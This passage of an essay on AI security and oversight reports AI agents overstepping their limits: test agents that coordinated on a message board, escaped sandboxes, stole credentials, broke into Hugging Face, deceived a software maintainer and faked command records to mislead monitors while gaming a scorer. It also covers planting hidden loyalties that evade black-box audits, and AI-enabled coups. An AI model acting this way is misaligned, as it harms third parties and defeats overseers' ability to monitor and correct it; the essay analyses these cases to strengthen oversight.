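The objection about stolen keys applies fully to the hospital, since a thief with the overseer's login has the overseer's powers. But the damage would be limited to one system, and the hospital would probably notice that its system had stopped, whereas the Greek wiretaps lasted for ten months. Nvidia's own distinction also supports the hospital's arrangement, because the hospital both depends on the system and controls the switch. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that many companies already keep spare keys to their own staff's devices, but they worry about extending such an arrangement to the whole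 world.

An operator's stop control can also cover too many systems. If a developer can stop its diagnostic model in 10,000 clinics with a single command, an attacker who steals one key can do the same, which puts the clinics in much the same position as Nvidia's customers. Giving each clinic its own stop control would limit the damage, but the developer would then have to contact all 10,000 if it discovered a dangerous fault.

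A channel for inspecting the AI system resembles police access more than a stop button does. An intruder who takes over the channel can read whatever the overseer can read, such as patients' records, and the hospital cannot undo that exposure by restarting the system.

### Breaking the circle

Engineers can avoid this circular dependence by making the approval depend on a small part of the system that they can protect especially well. The classic description is in James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written in 1972 for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson proposed a mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to use data or other resources. It had to be impossible for programs to bypass, impossible for anyone to tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

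For an AI agent, such a mechanism would be a gate between the agent and its tools. Claude Code's old approval system often failed the first requirement because so many users had written rules that let commands past it. Auto mode disables the broadest of those rules. To meet the second requirement, the gate and its settings should be kept where the agent's account cannot change them. The third requirement is the hardest to meet. A program that rejects payments above £500 is short enough to check line by line, but nobody can do that with the language model that decides which of Claude Code's commands are dangerous.

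A small gate cannot judge whether a user really wanted to delete a file, so it does not replace the model or the person. Its job is to make sure that somebody or something has made the judgement, and that the agent does only what they approved. It can do this in four steps:

1. The agent asks to take an action, and the gate holds it back.
2. The gate shows the person the exact action, such as the amount and account number of a payment, instead of the agent's description of it.
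3. The person's device signs her approval of that action with a secret key that the agent cannot use.
4. The gate checks the signature, carries out that action once, and refuses anything different.

A hijacked agent can still ask for something harmful, but it cannot change the request after the person has approved it. Hiding the agent's description can also prevent manipulation. The automatic check in Claude Code does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence its decision. The check did worse on the test of real overreaching actions when Anthropic gave it those explanations and the results from tools. People may not decide better without the explanations, because a bare command can be hard to understand.

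**Separate channels.** The signature is little use if the person approves the payment on the same computer the agent is using, because an intruder who controls that computer can change what the screen shows. The bank's gate could send the request to her phone, over a different network and with a different login. Before auto mode existed, the engineer who now uses it for all his coding built a prototype that sent sensitive requests to a person through Slack, a messaging app. This separates the channels only if the agent cannot post in Slack as that person.

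A stop command needs a separate channel even more, because an attacker may block it. Engineers can also design the AI system to run only while it keeps receiving signed messages to continue. Blocking the messages then stops the system, but anyone who can cut the connection can also stop it, and so can an ordinary network fault. Foster's proposed chip licences would have a similar weakness if the chips had to check them often.

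Requiring a second person's approval does little about inattention. If two testers each independently caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, at least one of them would object to only about 25 per cent of those commands. A second approver protects much better against a stolen login or a bribe, because the attacker has to compromise both people.

Requiring two people to agree before anyone can stop the system would be a mistake. Suppose each of two overseers is available 90 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has stolen any given login. If these are all independent, then:

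| Rule | Overseers can act when they need to | An attacker can act |
|---|---|---|
| Either person is enough | 99% | About 2% |
| Both people must agree | 81% | 0.01% |

The first rule is better for stopping the system, since a failure to stop may hurt someone. The second is better for restarting it or loosening its limits, since a delay usually does less harm than letting an attacker do either. This also answers part of the objection about speed in *Keys Under Doormats*. The police wanted to use their keys quickly, which ruled out splitting them. An overseer has to be quick only when stopping the system, so the hospital can split the keys that restart it.

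The channel an overseer uses to stop a model should accept only the stop command. If the overseer's login can also change the model's instructions or switch off its filters, anyone who steals the login can do those things too. If the login can only stop the system, a thief can do nothing worse than interrupt its operation.

Stopping may still be serious for a taxi in the middle of a junction, so the designer has to decide what "stop" means for each machine. A taxi might pull over at the next safe place, and a diagnostic model might return the scans to a doctor. A thief who gained access to the stop control could then cause delays and expense, but would find it much harder to cause a crash. Stopping a service that people depend on will still do some harm, so the hospital also needs a way to manage without the model.

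### When people are too slow

Some security specialists would rather take people out of fast decisions. In CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained*, Scott Orton, the chief executive of Owl Cyber Defense, argues that the most secure systems will be those with the least direct human interaction. He imagines an AI-driven attack on a town's water supply that manipulates valves and pumps in milliseconds. Staff at a security centre might not recognise the attack for hours, while an automatic defence could isolate the affected part of the network in seconds.

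Orton's company sells cyber defences and his example is invented, but he is right that nobody can approve a countermeasure in milliseconds. Claude Code's testers also did worse than the automatic check when speed was not the main problem, which suggests that replacing a person can sometimes improve the decision as well as speed it up.

But people can oversee the defence without approving each countermeasure. The water company's engineers can decide in advance which pumps the defence may isolate, and which must keep running because a hospital depends on them. Orton himself wants human oversight to become strategic, with people setting firm limits on what an AI system can do. The automatic shutdowns at the Saudi petrochemical plant worked in much this way. Engineers had chosen the conditions beforehand, and the controllers acted without human approval.

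Speed is also a weaker reason to automate the recovery than the defence, because once the defence has isolated the pumps, people usually have time to check whether the attack was real before reconnecting them. Claude Code has a similar but slower arrangement. After its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is there to ask.

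An attacker who learns what makes the automatic defence isolate a pump can imitate those signs and cut off the water without touching a valve. A person who had to approve every isolation might catch the trick, but would be too slow to stop a real attack. A better compromise is to let the defence isolate only a few pumps by itself, and require a person's approval before it cuts off the whole town.

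## What if the AI system itself exceeds its authorisation?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had hijacked them. Unlike the Mythos case, in which people used a model without permission, this one involved a model using other people's computers without permission.

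If safety covers accidents and security covers attacks, it is hard to say which failed. OpenAI's staff did not intend the break-in, so for them it was an accident. But the agents searched the internet for other people's login details, which is more like an attack than a mechanical failure.

### Accident, insider or both?

Calling the break-in a safety failure fits the view that safety concerns the harm a system does to the world. It also draws attention to the model's training, which the developer can change. But an agent stuck on a task keeps trying different approaches, so like an attacker it can find the rare flaw that an accident would almost never expose.

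An insider, in security terms, is someone who misuses privileges they legitimately hold. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to an internal server that supplied software packages, and the agents used the server to contact each other and reach the internet. Treating an AI system as a possible insider means including it in the threat model and giving it as few privileges as possible.

The comparison between AI systems and employees has limits. An employer can vet staff one at a time and threaten them with dismissal or prosecution. Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so vetting another copy adds little, and nobody can prosecute any of them. However, a developer can retrain a model, which an employer can't do with an employee's character.

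The best answer is that security and safety both failed, in different places. Hugging Face suffered an ordinary security failure and had to make the same repairs as after a human attack. OpenAI's system did the harm, which is a safety failure, and it got out through weaknesses in OpenAI's own security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes three cases involving its Claude models to a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend).

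Whether the incident is labelled a safety or a security problem affects who deals with it. A security team can fix the vulnerability in a server but may not know how to change what a model has learned, and the people who train the model may never hear about the vulnerability. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company plans to name in advance the teams that must respond and the people who can order a shutdown.

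### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, to contain the agents. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

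Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

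OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | They advised that the test could continue |
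| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the package server and gained administrator access to it | They rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | They investigated and began stopping the test |

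On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind, and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the login details and learned that it had already done so. The two companies realised only then that they might be investigating the same attack.

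OpenAI's overseers did not end the attack either. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspect that an unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's decisive alert.

### The Claude cases and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of it.

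AISI, the British institute, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code.

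Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would exceed its authorisation again, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when an alarm showed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

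### Isolation, monitoring and conduct

The three sets of cases look alike from outside, since in each a model acted against real organisations during a test. But different things went wrong:

| | Isolation | Monitoring | The model's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Agents broke through it | Alerts worked, but staff misjudged them or did not pass them on | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued |
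| Claude models | An evaluator left the internet connected | Anthropic mostly checked samples of records afterwards | Reckless, but the models may have doubted that the targets were real |
| AISI's tests | The sandbox held, but AISI had allowed internet access | A general alarm caught it after up to three days | Agents deceived people, though how well they understood that the people were real is unclear |

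An overseer needs epistemic access, meaning she must be able to know what the system is doing, and in these cases she could have lacked it in several ways. At Anthropic, nobody was watching most of the tests as they ran. AISI's staff could see network traffic but had no monitor for following what the agents were doing. At OpenAI, different people held different parts of the relevant knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The responders of 27 June had already found the message board, so more alarms would not have helped them.

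The cases also differ in how quickly people could stop the agents once they understood the danger. AISI needed an hour. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after its alert, but did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of models had been shut down. On 29 July it found one more version still in use. It is now building a tool that can stop a given test or type of agent across the company.

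The agents also worked on falsifying the record of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. However, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests with visible preparations. More skilful fakes would have been harder to find, so these cases don't rule them out.

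### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it mainly to impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board.

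The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret code that proves a task complete. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Most of the agents that joined the attack seem to have been looking for clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted the code and received full marks.

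The transcripts show that some agents doubted the attack was authorised. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what agents did. None of the agents they checked had concluded that the attack was part of the task, though they ran automated checks for this on only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. This evidence contradicts early reports, which suggested that the agents did not see what they were doing as wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in July that the models may not even have considered it cheating.

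Calling what happened in July an "outlier" makes it sound less worrying than it is. Both developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If it succeeds by cheating and the grader doesn't notice, the reward makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind its research model, the model probed forbidden parts of the system more often as the run went on. The combination of circumstances in July may have been rare, but training had been strengthening the behaviour for weeks.

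Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models in the July cases had not had this training. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks that slipped past its checks contributed to those cases too.

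The instructions may also have contributed. The Claude models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model that then reached a real site had some reason to think it was part of the exercise. Anthropic calls this conclusion "motivated reasoning", because the models may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

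AISI had never told its agents to leave real people alone, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing the tasks would not have prevented every case.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This is unlikely, because Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible for it, and AISI is a government body that had to admit its own mistakes. A more serious criticism is that outsiders still depend on the developers for most of what they know about the incidents.

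Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period and questions they could investigate, and could redact non-public information. Their remit excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour originated in training, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The three took no payment, but admit that some decisions about the report were affected by their wish to keep developers willing to invite investigators. They also had far too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

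METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results. These cases show that the July attack was not unique, but they are only weak evidence of how common such behaviour is without a count of all the times agents behaved properly.

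### What a pause can achieve

OpenAI's first pause failed. After the package server crashed, OpenAI suspended some of its tests, repaired the flaw it had found, and restarted on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet by another route. The repair had not changed the research model, which had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet were available and still had the behaviours it had learned.

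The later pauses were more extensive. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August Anthropic had resumed most of this training, but some tasks still needed human review.

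Anthropic had already tried a pause aimed at the causes of bad conduct. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, because new tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. The freeze probably reduced the problem, but the July cases show that some of it remained.

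The condition for ending a pause should match the reason for it. Repairing the server is enough after a crash, but if agents have attacked something, the developer also needs evidence that the model has changed, or that it could do no harm if it tried again.

### A safety case for training a model

A safety case could set out that evidence before training or testing starts. Safety cases usually concern finished products, but OpenAI's research model did its damage without ever becoming one. The argument would need to cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring around it:

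| Claim | Possible evidence | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not try to get out | Tests of its conduct; checks on what its training rewarded | It may act differently when a task is harder or lasts longer |
| It could not get out if it tried | Supervised attempts by the same model to escape | It may miss a flaw that thousands of later runs find |
| Someone would stop it in time | Drills that measure the time from alert to shutdown | Staff may take a real alert for a false alarm |

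Suppose a developer plans 10,000 runs. In 1 per cent of them the agent tries to get out, the sandbox stops 99 per cent of attempts, and monitors catch 90 per cent of the agents that escape. If these chances are independent, the expected number of undetected escapes is:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1

That is one escape for every ten such projects. Now suppose the agents can leave each other messages. Once one of them finds a way out, the others can use it, and the sandbox stops almost nobody:

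10,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.10 = 10

The expected number of escapes is 100 times higher, although the model is no worse and the monitors work as well as before. This is why the message board mattered. A safety case that treated each run as a separate trial would not have accounted for it, just as a calculation that treats two safeguards as independent is wrong when one password controls both.

In early experiments, OpenAI's research models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when the company gave them the instructions and software it uses for customers. This is encouraging for customers, but the incident happened in research, where OpenAI had left those protections out. The company also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it reached that conclusion after the incident, when its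 staff knew what to look for, and the same monitoring may not recognise the next incident.

### Can security take the place of good conduct?

A model can do some jobs on a computer with no connection to anything, where it can't attack a stranger, however badly it behaves. But most people want agents that can use e-mail, websites and other software. In AISI's tests, the agent that invented false identities was using a connection AISI had given it. AISI is now restricting that access, but no sandbox can stop an agent from lying to someone it is allowed to contact.

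Security also depends on a model's conduct because both developers rely heavily on monitors that read its written reasoning, and these work only if the model writes down what it is really planning. In July the agents did so, openly stating their plans to deceive the scorer. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, in case it learns to hide its intentions, but Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally done this in some training runs. If a model learned to conceal its plans, overseers could judge it only by its actions, and OpenAI's agents were already practising how to fake theirs.

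Security can more reliably delay the harm. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents' first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server and the first command they ran on one. If staff had stopped everything an hour after the theft, they would have prevented most of what followed.

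That time is useful only if people use it to find out what the model has learned. Agents first reached the internet through the package server on 26 May, 46 days before they got into Hugging Face's servers. During those weeks, OpenAI's staff saw the message board at least twice and repaired the server once, but the company says they did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant.

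## When does security work against safety, oversight or accountability?

Measures that keep attackers away from an AI system can also keep out the people who should be checking it. When outside investigators examined OpenAI's agents in 2026, OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. This was reasonable, because details of its network would help the next attacker. But it would also let OpenAI remove embarrassing facts, and readers can't tell the two kinds of redaction apart.

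### Secrecy and scrutiny

Safety engineers can publish their failures more freely than security engineers can, because attackers can use reports of security failures. Qi and colleagues describe how this affected American nuclear policy. When the United States considered sharing its techniques with other countries, sharing safety techniques was often more feasible than sharing security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

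For ordinary flaws, software companies have a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw after it is repaired. But prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so waiting for a repair could mean never publishing. It seems better to publish how often an attack works, which products it affects and how to limit the damage, but to give the attack text only to developers and testers.

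Qi and colleagues note that many companies now treat a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question, as confidential. The prompt may be valuable or contain private data, but it also affects how the model treats people. An auditor who cannot see it may be unable to tell whether an odd answer comes from the model or from its instructions. Khlaaf and Myers West point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military use makes this worse, because corporate secrecy hides how a company built the system and classification hides how the armed forces use it.

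### What an auditor can learn by asking questions

Auditors often have only black-box access: they can send a model questions and read its answers. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, auditors can also examine the model's internal calculations or train it further to uncover hidden behavior. They may also need the training data and the developer's own test records.

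Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested what questioning a model can reveal. They gave small open models a secret loyalty, which makes a model covertly advance someone's interests while appearing to work normally. When a user held extreme views that would help a certain politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that involved a different kind of user or a different politician.

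The auditors tried five ways of questioning the models. None revealed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know which politician it served, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. Knowing the politician raised the detection rate to at most 17 per cent, and many of the methods still found nothing. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without the politician's name.

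Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate random samples of 100 conversations for how worrying they were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when there were more. At 3 per cent, a sample of 100 has roughly a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one planted conversation. If only one conversation in 10,000 were planted, that chance would fall to 1 per cent, so the auditor would need to search far more of the data.

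The experiment is good evidence that auditors need more than a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger did not test access to the model's internal calculations, so their experiment supports access to data more directly. They cite Marks and colleagues, who recovered some hidden objectives under controlled conditions. Methods that examine a model's internals could find an objective that direct questioning missed.

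More access also gives a thief more to take from the auditor:

| Access | What it can reveal | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Behaviour in cases the auditor thinks to try | Little more than a customer could learn |
| The inside of the model | Some behaviour that questions miss | Possibly the weights |
| Training data and records | Planted examples; conduct that training rewarded | Trade secrets and personal data |

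An auditor can do her job without taking confidential material away. She works in a secure test facility on the developer's premises, using computers that let her run and examine the model but not copy it. To check that the developer has not given her a better-behaved model, she can compare its cryptographic fingerprint with that of the version customers use. Staff check her notes for secrets before she leaves. If those staff work for the developer, they can also remove criticism, so a third party should settle disputes about what she may publish.

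An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can follow a model through training instead of seeing only the finished product. The outside investigation at OpenAI was a short version of this, and it gave outsiders records they could not have obtained by questioning the model. But an evaluator who depends on the company for the next invitation has a reason to soften any criticism.

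Every embedded evaluator is another insider who could leak something, but the added risk is small in a large company. If each of 2,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of letting a stranger in, adding ten evaluators raises the chance that at least one does from 86.5 to 86.6 per cent. Independent scrutiny is worth that added risk, provided the evaluators are no more careless than the staff.

The public will still have to rely on what auditors report. The car industry partly addresses this with security assurance cases, which are the counterpart of safety cases and include evidence such as test results and code reviews. Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, says that manufacturers can draw on their experience with safety cases, but should be cautious because the fields differ. One difference is that evidence for security can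 help an attacker. An AI developer could publish its claims and assumptions in general terms and let an auditor check the evidence in private.

### Failing open and failing closed

The designer of an electrically locked door has to decide what happens when the power fails. A door that "fails open" unlocks, so people can escape from a fire, but a burglar can get in by cutting the power. A door that "fails closed" stays locked, which keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside.

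Many buildings keep burglars out without trapping people inside by using a door that stays locked from the outside but opens from the inside with a mechanical handle. This works because burglars and people escaping approach the door from different sides. AI systems rarely have such a clear separation between attackers and the people who need access.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and the program that monitors the system stops working. If the AI system fails open, it keeps running and nobody is watching for errors or attacks. If it fails closed, it stops, and patients wait longer while nurses sort them by hand.

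It might seem that an hour without monitoring is just an ordinary hour with one safeguard missing. But an attacker may have disabled the monitor. Suppose ordinary faults break it in one hour out of 1,000, while attacks happen in one hour out of 10,000 and always begin by breaking it. Then:

chance of an attack when the monitor is down ≈ 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9%

The chance of an attack is 0.01 per cent in an hour chosen at random, but about 900 times higher, or 9 per cent, in an hour when monitoring is lost. If an attack would do 100 units of harm, an unmonitored hour carries about 9 units of expected harm. Stopping for an hour might do only 1 unit of harm at a clinic for routine eye checks, so the clinic's system should fail closed, meaning that it stops when monitoring is lost. Stopping might do 30 units of harm at an overcrowded emergency department, so the system there should keep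 running.

Failing closed also lets attackers stop the system by breaking its monitor. The best response to both problems is usually to limit what the system can do, rather than keep it fully running or shut it down. The emergency department could let its AI system keep suggesting an order, with a nurse confirming each suggestion, but remove its permission to change patients' records. The hospital should also set a time limit, or a temporary arrangement without monitoring may become permanent.

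Tests of unreleased models can nearly always fail closed, because no patients are waiting for the results.

A similar choice arises when a system can't write to its log. A lender can make its loan system wait, since a late decision usually does less harm than one nobody can explain afterwards. An emergency department can't wait, so its staff need to keep a paper record.

### When the person with the keys is the problem

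Access controls check whether a person has permission to use a system, not whether she should have it. Volkswagen itself installed the software it used to cheat in emissions tests, so keeping out hackers would not have helped. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron as examples of the danger of concentrated power without accountability.

Qi and colleagues point out that providers of AI services may also act as adversaries, because their ordinary access lets them read all the logs on their servers. Encrypting a customer's messages on the way to the provider doesn't stop the provider from reading them.

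Security can make it harder to remove someone who misuses a system. Encryption that prevents thieves from reading the weights also prevents an investigator from reading them, and software that accepts only signed changes can prevent an engineer from deleting a harmful instruction. Staff monitoring can identify a whistleblower. Requiring two people's approval gives little protection if the same boss can dismiss both.

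In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued for an extreme version of this worry, that a small group could use AI to seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help or may warn others. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, the plotters would need far fewer people. They could make the systems openly or secretly loyal to themselves, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

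*AI Integrity* warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation to plant such loyalties if AI abilities suddenly improve. It also says that no court has yet tested whether America's main computer-crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. The law would much more clearly apply to an attacker who made the same change with a stolen password.

A loyalty that could help someone seize power would have to be much more flexible than the one Lamerton and Roger planted. Even theirs needed careful training. When they left out examples teaching the model whom not to support, it also supported other politicians in 19 per cent of the relevant tests. But their paper has only two authors, so planting a limited loyalty in a small model evidently doesn't require a large conspiracy.

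One objection to the argument about coups is that it depends on abilities AI systems may not have for years, if ever. No present system can run a ministry or command an army by itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup is imminent, but it does little to justify leaving one executive in sole control, since that person would be well placed to block later attempts to share control.

A person who used AI to take over a country would have to give AI systems enormous power while removing the people who might check them. This could also make it easier for a badly behaved system to take power for itself. Some people worry more about that outcome, and the coup could make it more likely, even though it may seem to them a lesser evil because someone still controls the AI.

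The most difficult objection to sharing control of a powerful model is that it gives more people access, and each of them is another target for a thief. Developers can reduce this conflict with security by letting more people inspect the model and veto changes than can copy and run it. An outside auditor, for example, doesn't need a copy of the weights to veto a change.

### What "authorised" has to mean

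Suppose a hospital director orders her engineers to make the emergency department's AI system move the hospital's donors up the queue. By the usual standards of security, nothing has gone wrong, because she runs the hospital, the engineers use their own logins, and the log accurately records every change.

For security to serve oversight, "authorised" must mean more than having a valid login. The person must have received her power under rules she cannot change alone, use it for its intended purpose, and answer to somebody who can see what she did and take the power away. The director does not use her power for its intended purpose, and if she can dismiss anyone who objects, she does not answer to anybody in this sense either.

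Legal permission isn't enough either, because a government that controls its legislature can give itself permission for almost anything. But a mistaken order isn't necessarily illegitimate. A director who honestly misjudges which patients are most urgent has made a bad decision, and her overseers can correct it if they have the knowledge and power.

*AI Integrity* points out that organisations already blur the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. Every developer influences what its model says, for example by telling it to avoid insults. One test for telling the two apart is whether the developer would publish the instruction. A company that openly tells its shopping assistant to recommend its own products may annoy customers, but they can allow for the bias or go elsewhere, which they can't do if the instruction is secret. Disclosure is not enough, though, because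 a ruler may demand loyalty openly.

Security tools can help enforce these conditions if they also restrict the owner. The hospital could send its log fingerprints to an auditor the director did not choose, and require that auditor's approval for changes to how the AI system ranks patients. The director would still run the hospital but could not secretly change the queue.

### Two institutes change their names

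Governments also have to decide which dangers their experts should study. Qi and colleagues describe a 2024 debate about the scope of the US AI Safety Institute. Some feared that definitions of AI safety had grown too broad, while others replied that meeting safety goals required a broader scope. In 2025, Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team working on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless said its work "won't change".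 The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example by funding a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. As he described it, "security" covered much of what other people call safety.

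The American change was broader in tone. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". The department told CAISI to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

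CAISI also had to be industry's main contact in the government and help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks are hard to reconcile with testing the same companies' products, because an alarming result could give a foreign government a reason to regulate them. The instruction to look for backdoors mentions the AI systems of America's adversaries, but an executive at an American company could also plant a secret loyalty in an AI system.

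People disagreed about how much the American change mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from public accountability and reducing long-term risks, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the opposite view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

Both institutes have kept testing models. By 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was studying how agents behave as well as how they help attackers, and CAISI had assessed the hacking abilities of Chinese open-weight models. The British institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is wider than its name suggests. This supports Kyle's claim of continuity, but it reveals little about bias, which he had said was not the institute's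 job.

In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported a worry that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, warned against treating bias and harmful content as separate matters, and feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue. Lutnick's statement suggests this fear was reasonable. But Sestito doubted the new names would change much, because he thought efforts so far had been "largely ineffective anyway".

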